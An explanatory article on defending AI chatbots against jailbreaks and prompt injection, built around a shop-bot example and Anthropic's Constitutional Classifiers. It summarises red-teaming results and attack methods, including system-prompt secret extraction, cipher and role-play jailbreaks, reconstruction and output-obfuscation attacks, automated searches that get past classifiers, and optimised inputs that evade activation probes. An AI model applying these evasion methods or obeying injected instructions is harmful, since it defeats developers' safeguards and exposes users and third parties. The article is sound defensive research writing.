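# Defences against jailbreak prompts: detecting malicious inputs versus removing the conditions an attack needs

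## What a jailbreak needs, and two ways to stop it

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to produce something its safeguards exist to prevent. Most jailbreaks target chat models like ChatGPT and Claude, which developers train to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a hospital's computers. Testers have so far kept finding ways around those refusals. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined leading models for two years, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

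Defences against jailbreaks fall into two broad groups. Detection checks whether an input, an output or a signal inside the model is malicious and blocks it if so, much as a spam filter does. Condition removal takes away something the attack needs, so it can still work when a detector would have missed the attack.

### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse late in their training. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a typical training sequence in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems (2025). Developers first train a neural network on a vast amount of internet text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The resulting model can continue almost any text, pleasant or not. Developers then train it on a much smaller set of exemplary answers. Next, people compare answers and mark the better ones, and a second network learns from their judgements to score answers.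 In the last stage, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. If the examples and judgements favour declining dangerous requests, the model becomes likely to continue such requests with a refusal.

"Likely" is about as strong a word as the method supports, because the network retains much of what it learned in the first stage. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys experiments in which researchers gave finished models a little more training, in one case on only 100 harmful examples, and found them much easier to jailbreak afterwards. This requires control over the model's training, which someone typing into a chat window doesn't have, but the results suggest how easily a model's tendency to refuse can be weakened.

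### What the model reads

When a customer types a question into a shop's chat window, the model receives more than the question. The input usually starts with the system prompt, in which the application's developer sets out the bot's job, tone and rules. The customer's earlier messages and the model's replies follow, and then the new message. If the model can search the web or look up an order, the input also includes the results of those tool calls. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the corresponding roles as system, user, assistant and tool.

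Software joins all of this into one stream of text, with markers to show which role each piece belongs to. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Japanese language model, describes turning the separate strings of a conversation into "a single token sequence". Developers try to train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above a web page, but this ranking is a learned tendency, and no mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

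Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how several models process role markers internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), on identical passages of web text under different role markers, so the probes could learn only from the markers. When they ran the probes on text whose style suggested one role and whose marker indicated another, the readings mostly matched the style. In a harmless conversation about gardening, the passages in which the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned to itself scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct marker, and 85% again after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text.

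### Universal jailbreaks and prompt injections

A single jailbreak may be of little use to an attacker. One toxic sentence embarrasses the developer, but a person trying to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row. A universal jailbreak, one technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, is more serious. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares it to a recipe for consistently extracting harmful, accurate information. Universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least on some models. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations.

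A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model follows as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate. The attacker is a third party, and NIST notes that the person harmed is often the user, whose private data leaks or whose software stops working. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and works against the developer's intentions, and any harm falls mostly on other people.

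The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection when the user is the attacker, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) classifies jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should first check who the attacker was in each.

### Five conditions

Suppose a shop puts a discount code in its customer-service bot's system prompt. The bot may give the code to customers whose parcel came late and to nobody else. A customer whose parcel came on time writes in, claims to be the regional manager and asks for the code. Nothing dangerous is at stake, but the attack has much the same parts as a serious one. There are five conditions that such an attack may need, though few attacks need them all:

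1. Context the attacker can write. The customer controls the message box, and whatever goes into the box goes into the stream. In some applications the customer also controls the record of earlier turns, including what the bot supposedly said.
2. Authority the attacker can claim. The bot has no way to see a staff badge. It has a sentence asserting that there is one.
3. An internal state that leads to compliance. Somewhere between reading the message and writing the reply, the model's activations have to take a form that produces the code rather than a polite no.
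4. A model that has the dangerous ability. For the shop this is simply the code. For a weapons request it is knowledge the network picked up in training.
5. Repeated attempts with feedback. A customer who gets a refusal can reword the message and send it again.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, tested a situation very close to the shop's. They gave 363 models a random 16-character code in the system prompt, with an explicit order never to reveal it, and had an AI agent under human guidance try to extract it. The agent got the code from 296 models. Another 17 were unusable for the test, and the 50 that did not reveal the code include many of the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the code was meaningless, the result doesn't establish how the same models would treat a bank password. It also doesn't measure their willingness to help with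 weapons.

Researchers can measure at least part of the internal state. Ye and colleagues took 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data and sorted them by how much role confusion their probes measured. The attack worked in 2% of cases in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. They took these measurements before the model produced the first token of its reply.

Repeating a harmful request makes it more likely to succeed, even without a clever prompt. As a baseline, Luo and Han sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to several models and counted a request as successful if any of its attempts got through. On Vicuna, an old open model, 58 of the 100 succeeded within 5 attempts, 83 within 15, 94 within 36 and 98 within 80. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 5, 5, 6 and 9. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is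 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, so a defence that fails on 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that succeed within several attempts.

Feedback makes jailbreaks harder to stop, because real attackers change their message between attempts instead of sending the same one 80 times. An adaptive attacker knows the defence or can probe it, and adjusts the attack to it.

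### Protecting the discount code

The shop could start with detection. A classifier labels each incoming message as allowed or blocked, and the manager's message looks suspicious enough to block. The classifier can be a separate model or a small component that reads the main model's internals. A second check could search the bot's replies for the code. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also screen both prompts and answers, but for far more serious content.

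Such a filter can make two kinds of error. It may block a harmless request, such as one for a discount from a customer whose parcel is late, and the share of harmless requests it blocks is its false positive rate. It may also miss an attack that is worded differently. David C is wary of anything resembling a list of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. NIST warns that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, in which case the second layer adds less protection than it seems to.

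The shop could instead take the discount code out of the system prompt and have the checkout software look up the delivery date and apply the discount if one is due. The bot then has no code to give, however convincing the customer is. Serpa and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of system prompts and putting consequential actions behind deterministic checks outside the model. CaMeL applies this idea to AI agents by using ordinary code to control what the model's tools may do with untrusted data.

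The shop can remove several of the other conditions too. If it stores the conversation on its own server, the customer can't edit the bot's earlier replies. If managers have to log in, the bot can ignore a customer who merely claims to be one. A cap on messages limits the retries. For systems with tools, David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

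The example favours condition removal because the bot never needed the code, whereas a chemistry tutor needs to know chemistry. Much of what makes a model useful to a chemist or a security engineer is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the text of a request often doesn't reveal which purpose the user has. NIST warns that removing harmful material from training data may also make a model worse at detecting harmful content, so one defence could weaken the other. A filter leaves the useful knowledge in place, and a developer can add one to a finished model.

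### Three strengths of guarantee

If the shop tries its filter on 1,000 known attack messages and the filter stops 990, the 99% rate strictly holds only for those messages. Such a rate can collapse against new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but for most of the 12 the rate rose above 90%. Measured results are still informative, particularly about the effort an attack takes. AISI, for example, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But these results only reflect what attackers have managed so far, and someone else may manage more.

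A bound proved under stated assumptions covers attackers nobody has met yet. Nasr and colleagues point out that cryptographers typically define security this way, over every possible attacker within some limit on computing power. The shop can prove a modest bound of its own. Suppose the code is eight random characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, which gives 36^8, or about 2.8 trillion, possibilities. If the code is nowhere in the bot's input and the checkout locks after ten wrong guesses, a customer who can only guess has a chance of finding it below one in 280 billion, whatever their strategy. The bound depends heavily on these assumptions. If a locked-out customer can open a new account and keep guessing, the bound applies per account and the customer's total chance rises.

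The third strength is impossibility by construction. David C's model for it comes from databases, where attackers used to insert commands through web forms. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database so that it cannot be treated as a command. David C doubts that language models will ever get an equivalent fix, since a model has no separate place to put the data. If that is right, guarantees of this kind have to come from the software around the model. The shop has one such guarantee, because the bot cannot reveal a code that never enters its input and that it never saw in training. This guarantee does not cover other ways of getting an undeserved discount, such as tampering with the delivery records.

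### Where the families overlap

Researchers have not agreed on a boundary between the two families, and many sort defences along other lines. Yi and colleagues divide them into prompt-level and model-level methods, according to whether the defence modifies the protected model. Their model-level group includes two forms of detection, one that identifies malicious prompts from the model's internal gradients and one that filters the output with a separate model. Luo and Han sort defences into six stages, from training to a final check on the output, and two of their tools appear at two stages. NIST lists query limits and bans alongside filters, and reserves the label "indirect mitigations" for measures such as cleaning the training data or designing a system on the assumption that its model will misbehave.

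A classifier that reads a model's internal state is the hardest defence to categorise because it can be used for either approach. The system can detect attacks by blocking a reply whenever the classifier's score is high, or the developer can use the same score to retrain the model until the state stops arising, which removes a condition the attack needs. Account bans involve both approaches, since the provider must detect an attacker before it can take away their remaining attempts.

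## How Constitutional Classifiers screen prompts and answers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, built to stop its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They screen the user's prompts and the model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic has published detailed results, including accounts of the attacks that got through.

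### Keyword lists, perplexity filters and guard models

The simplest detector is a list of forbidden words. It takes very little compute and blocks users who ask for a nerve agent by name, but it also wrongly blocks historians writing about one, and users can get around it with a little rewording. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models, reports that keyword filters also struggle with adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string that a program optimises until adding it to a harmful request makes the model comply. Most of these strings look like gibberish, so they contain no words worth putting on a list.

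Gibberish is easy to spot in another way. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and a text's perplexity measures how improbable those tokens are on average. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ₜ).

A perplexity of 50 means the text was as hard to predict as if each token had come from 50 equally likely options. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold.

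Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a perplexity filter on five small open models and caught essentially every prompt with a machine-made suffix. When they let the attacker optimise for low perplexity as well, the attack mostly became less effective, because the program had trouble finding text that was both fluent and effective. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better. With ten tokens, the attack succeeded 52% of the time and got past the filter 32% of the time. The bigger problem was that the filter flagged 6% of ordinary, harmless instructions in its basic form and 9% when it scored the text in short windows. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that computer code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so such a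 filter might frequently flag a programmer's harmless prompts.

Perplexity filters also have nothing to detect when a person writes the jailbreak in normal prose. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested one on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. The filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 checks across six open models and five thresholds.

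A guard model is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, so it can respond to the meaning of a request as well as its wording. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe training the smallest Llama 2 model on about 10,500 labelled prompts and answers. Llama Guard's input contains a conversation and a written policy with six categories of unsafe content, such as criminal planning. Its output is "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories the text violates. Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can change it without retraining the model.

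Llama Guard classifies prompts and answers as two separate tasks, which the moderation tools of the time did not do. In one of Inan and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, so only the answer is unsafe. Later guard models extend the idea. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Llama Guard 4, which also handles images, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of reasoning models that apply whatever policy the developer writes.

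Guard models do best on attacks that resemble their training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the models' training data. Two of the ten sometimes produced harmful content instead of blocking it.

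### From a constitution to a classifier

Anthropic generates the training data for its classifiers from written rules, so it can produce a large and varied set without waiting for real attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call these rules a constitution, which lists in ordinary English the kinds of content the classifiers should block and the kinds they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The allowed list is meant to help the classifiers learn where the boundary lies, and Sharma and colleagues found it essential for limiting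 refusals of harmless requests.

The researchers then used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, to write questions in every category and both harmful and harmless answers to them. They used software to create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks. Finally, they added a large pool of harmless material so that the classifier would also train on plenty of ordinary questions. To respond to a new kind of attack or cover a new subject, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

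Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on this data, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before Claude answers, looking for harmful requests and for attempts to set up a code between the user and the model. Catching these attempts matters because the output classifier sees only the answer, and an answer in code may be meaningless without the prompt that explains it.

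The output classifier has a harder task because chatbots show their answers as they write them. If the classifier waited for the complete answer, the user would already have read nearly all of it. Instead, it estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that probability crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer.

To train it, the researchers labelled whole answers as harmful or harmless and penalised the classifier at every token for the gap between its score and the label. Call the score after token *t* *p*ₜ. At the start of training, the penalty depended on *p*ₜ itself. Over the first three-quarters of training, it shifted gradually to the highest score so far:

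(1 − *ω*) × *p*ₜ + *ω* × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ), with *ω* rising from 0 to 1.

The running maximum matches the system's behaviour in use, where a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer. Training on the maximum from the beginning tended to be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would affect what the classifier learned.

### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by red-teaming it, which means having people attack it to find weaknesses. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A language model graded each answer by comparing its content with what an unguarded model would give, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

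No participant succeeded on all ten questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports passed the halfway mark on more than six questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report met this standard on more than five questions, and the best participant met it on six across all their reports. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found a fault in the surrounding software that had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier triggered.

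Many of the highest-scoring reports seem to have exploited the grading. Some participants asked vaguer, more innocent versions of the questions, and others got very long answers that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers would have been much less useful to a weapon-maker than their scores suggest. They also explain why partial success may not be enough. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer on each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, and the researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

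The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that blocks so much ought to be hard to get past, but no company could sell access to it. The bounty result is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The new classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The set of attacks was fixed, though, so it did not adapt to the classifiers as a person's attempts would.

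### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. Participants had a week to get it to answer all eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

No participant got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, which needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer in the prompt for the last. The other two used methods that didn't qualify as universal under the contest rules. The successful strategies included ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000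 in total.

Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while somebody trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could look for people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness they were exploiting. But only 339 people took part, and they had only a week. The challenge showed that people with no inside access could break a practical version of the system, though with difficulty.

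### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that worked when Anthropic kept attacking its own system. A reconstruction attack scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model put them back together. An output obfuscation attack gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance with riddles or substitute words. Both exploit the fact that one classifier checks only the prompt and the other checks only the answer.

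Attacks like these can make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% right without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Someone who got past the classifiers this way to seek help with a weapon would therefore get noticeably worse chemistry advice. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces the model's performance less.

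The researchers' first fix was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. An answer written as a riddle about the weather looks harmless by itself, but much less so when the prompt explains what the weather stands for. In red-teaming with eight questions, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got substantial answers to more than five. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 were universal and took an average of 27 hours to find, while one of the 2 was universal and took 100 hours.

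The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so the researchers put a less compute-intensive one in front of it. This first classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious, about 10%, to the exchange classifier. It can have a low threshold for suspicion because a false alarm at this stage only takes some extra computing time, and the user never notices.

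They then replaced the cheap classifier with something cheaper still, a linear probe. While Claude writes an answer, it produces activations at every token, and the probe computes a weighted sum of them:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*.

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token *t*, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A high *z*ₜ means the activations resemble those from harmful exchanges. Because Claude computes the activations anyway, scoring them takes little extra computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 extra operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

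A probe that screens unfinished answers needs careful training because two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns dangerous. If the training penalised every token equally, the probe would learn to score the shared paragraph as half dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), so that the penalty falls mainly on the tokens the probe scores as most likely harmful. The probe can then give the opening paragraph a low score with almost no penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

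In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The verdict combines both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination beat either one alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On red-teaming data, their scores agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers.

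Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. "Vulnerabilities" here are high-risk ones per thousand red-teaming queries, and computing cost is relative to the older design.

| Design | Computing cost | Vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
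| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the first version. It also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The final system's rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the older design in the table, and the two middle designs refused slightly less than the final one.

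The evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. With only one discovery, the estimated rate is very uncertain. If discoveries were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the older design's rate. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

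A footnote gives a more direct reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report a similar expert attack on the final system, which they say guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has also added classifiers to later models, including Claude Fable 5.

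### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most published jailbreaks were built to beat models without a filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Findings of the ACL, 2026), Xin, Chen and colleagues ran ten known attacks on seven models and passed the prompts and answers through six filters, including Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and the researchers conclude that earlier work probably overstated the danger of these jailbreaks in practice.

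Requiring only one of the six filters to flag a prompt is a generous standard, since one of them, PromptGuard, also flagged every harmless prompt in the test. Other filters still did well. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a detector, caught 99% of plainly worded harmful requests with a false positive rate of 14%, and Llama Guard caught 96% with a false positive rate of 6%. The researchers had matched the harmless prompts to the harmful ones by topic, using requests such as one for a history of bomb technology, so the false positive rates on everyday traffic should be lower.

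Xin and colleagues also observed that attacks which get past filters tend to work less well on the model behind them. Disguise has a drawback, as the GPQA scores suggested, but it may be a small one for an attacker who takes the filter into account. In a small follow-up, the researchers took an automated attack that rewrites its prompt over several rounds and changed its goal so that an attempt counted only if the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. This raised the success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter, and the average number of rounds from 2.0 to 3.4.

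The filter lowered the success rate by nine points, but an extra round or two of automatic rewriting would hardly deter an attacker. Xin and colleagues still take the result as a sign that filters meaningfully increase the effort an attack takes. The test used a small open model and a filter that missed 23% of harmful requests even when they weren't disguised, so it can't show how a stronger pairing would do. The hours that testers spent on Constitutional Classifiers suggest that a better filter can increase that effort much more.

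Probes may be harder to fool than filters that read text. Anthropic argues that an attacker can craft inputs that trick the model's final output, but will find it much harder to manipulate its internal representations. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection can disappear when the attacker has the model's weights and the detector. Zhang and colleagues optimised attacks against HiddenDetect, which compares a model's activations with those typical of a refusal. HiddenDetect's detection rate fell to nearly zero. On the open model Vicuna, 90% of attempts both jailbroke the model and evaded detection. Zhang and colleagues' own detector, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, still caught 85% of the attacks they aimed at it.

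These results matter most for open models, where anyone can download the weights. Someone using Claude's chat window can't see the activations or the probe's score, and can learn about them only from whether an answer gets blocked. Anthropic's probe also covers all the layers, while Zhang and colleagues attribute HiddenDetect's failure to its covering only some of them. Even with these differences, the probe might still fail if the weights leaked.

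### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a million requests include 10 harmful ones, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 harmful requests and flags about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its roughly 510 alarms are real.

The two rates come from different tests, and no single system has demonstrated both. The first practical version stopped roughly 95% of machine-generated attacks, and its successor refused 0.05% of real traffic. The number of harmful requests is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would raise 950 true alarms and 500 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be right.

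If only 10 in a million requests are attacks, better detection hardly helps. A classifier that caught every attack would raise an average of 0.5 more true alarms per million requests. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, but for half of the alarms to be real, it would have to fall more than 50-fold, from 0.05% to about one in 105,000. The older rate of 0.38% would produce 3,800 false alarms per million requests, and the perplexity filter that flagged 6% of harmless prompts would produce about 60,000.

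The harm from false alarms depends on what follows them. In Anthropic's design, the probe's alarms lead only to a second check, so the 55,000 exchanges it would escalate out of a million use some extra computing time. If the final verdict wrongly blocks an exchange, the user loses an answer, which is annoying but usually bearable. If a company banned every user after a single alarm, it would ban more than 50 innocent people for each attacker.

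False alarms are also more common on some subjects than others. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about making a bomb-shaped cake, which sounds dangerous but is harmless. A baker might ask that once, but chemists and toxicologists use dangerous-sounding words every day, so their rate of false alarms could be much higher than the 0.05% average.

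Repeated requests make attackers easier to distinguish from ordinary users, but a filter that classifies each exchange separately does not use this information. If the classifier's errors were independent, someone who sent 20 harmful requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through, but would set off 19 alarms on average. An ordinary user who sent 20 requests would set off an average of 0.01.

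## Account bans and monitors that remember earlier attempts

A filter that checks each query in isolation treats an attacker's thousandth attempt like the first. Even if it blocks 999 attempts in a row, the attacker loses only time and the price of the queries, and each block hints at what to change. A provider can make retries scarcer or riskier by closing accounts, limiting how many queries each account may send, or keeping records so that a monitor can compare new queries with old ones.

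### How quickly attempts add up

Recall that when each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

An attacker facing a defence that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts and a 98% chance in 400, according to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026).

A better classifier only delays this. When *p* is small, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* attempts for a 50% chance of success and about 3/*p* for a 95% chance. Cutting *p* from 1% to 0.01% raises the second figure from about 300 attempts to about 30,000, which would take a person a long time to type but is very little work for a program.

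The formula assumes that every harmful request has the same chance of getting through, which is rarely true. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the chance vary between requests. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 400 attempts at each request would succeed on only about half of them, instead of 98%. Luo and Han's baseline test of Claude Sonnet 4 looks more like this uneven case. Plain repetition raised the number of successful requests from 5 out of 100 within 5 attempts to only 9 within 80, when equal vulnerability would have implied about 56.

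*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that grading errors also accumulate over many attempts. If the model that grades attacks mistakes 1% of failures for successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 400 failed attempts is 98%. Repeating an attack may therefore seem more effective than it is.

An adaptive attacker can do much better than the formula suggests, because each attempt builds on the ones before. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes an automated search that learned only whether the classifier had blocked each query. The search got past the Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with about 660,000 queries costing about $330, and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries costing about $210.

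Those prices come to well under a tenth of a cent per query, but they leave out most of what a real attacker would need. The search took months to develop, and Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled people. The researchers also used accounts that were exempt from bans. They expect that an ordinary account would probably have been closed after so many blocked queries, and they recommend that providers monitor queries in batches as well as individually. Their result is good evidence about the classifiers alone, but much weaker evidence about the whole system an ordinary customer faces.

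### Bans and rate limits

A ban stops all further attempts from an account. Suppose a classifier blocks a tenth of the 660,000 queries in an attack, and the provider closes each account after ten blocks. The attacker would use up 6,600 accounts. If each account cost $5 to set up, they would cost $33,000 in total, 100 times as much as the queries.

Waiting for ten blocks also protects most ordinary users. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, somebody who sends 1,000 harmless requests will get an average of 0.5 false blocks and will almost never reach ten. But a toxicologist whose questions set off the filter 1% of the time would reach ten after about 1,000 requests. A provider therefore needs a way to correct mistaken bans. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. The bans were for all kinds of violations, so the figures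 don't show how many users were trying to jailbreak Claude.

Some attackers can replace accounts faster than a provider can close them. In February 2026, Anthropic described services that secretly resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, about three times the number in the example above. The customers wanted to copy Claude's abilities into their own models, which is different from jailbreaking, but a jailbreaker could presumably use the same kind of service. Anthropic says the networks also send traffic through other companies' cloud platforms, so the evidence against a single attacker may be spread across several services.

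Rate limits have the same weakness. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would stretch 660,000 queries over almost two years on one account, but an attacker with 660 accounts could send them all in a day. A simpler attack that needs only a few hundred attempts would fit within one account's daily cap. Lowering the cap to stop it would also block programmers who send thousands of legitimate queries a day through automated tools.

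Bans and rate limits depend on whether the provider can tell that several accounts belong to the same person. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude that, for one family of attacks, no monitor that rarely blocks harmless users can withstand repeated attempts from accounts it cannot link. They suggest better identity checks, or a real cost for each new account, as possible remedies.

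### Comparing each query with earlier ones

A monitor can try to link the queries themselves when it cannot link the accounts. Computer scientists call a filter stateless if it judges each query alone and stateful if it uses a record of earlier queries. Write *x*ₜ for the query at time *t*, and let 1 mean "block" and 0 mean "allow". A stateless classifier computes

*C*(*x*ₜ) ∈ {0, 1},

while a stateful one computes

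*C*ₛ(*x*ₜ, *S*ₜ₋₁) ∈ {0, 1},

where *S*ₜ₋₁ is the state, meaning whatever the system has stored about earlier queries. After each query, an update rule *U* produces the new state, *S*ₜ = *U*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), and the state begins empty. A stateful classifier can therefore allow a message on Monday and block the identical message on Tuesday because of what other people sent in between.

The idea comes from image recognition. Attackers often try to fool an image classifier by sending it many slightly altered copies of one picture, and from 2018 researchers proposed catching them by looking for near-duplicates. In 2023, an adaptive attack broke several of these defences. Detecting repeated attempts is even harder with text, because attackers can reword a request freely and because harmless users often send a chatbot similar requests, such as asking for help with a cover letter.

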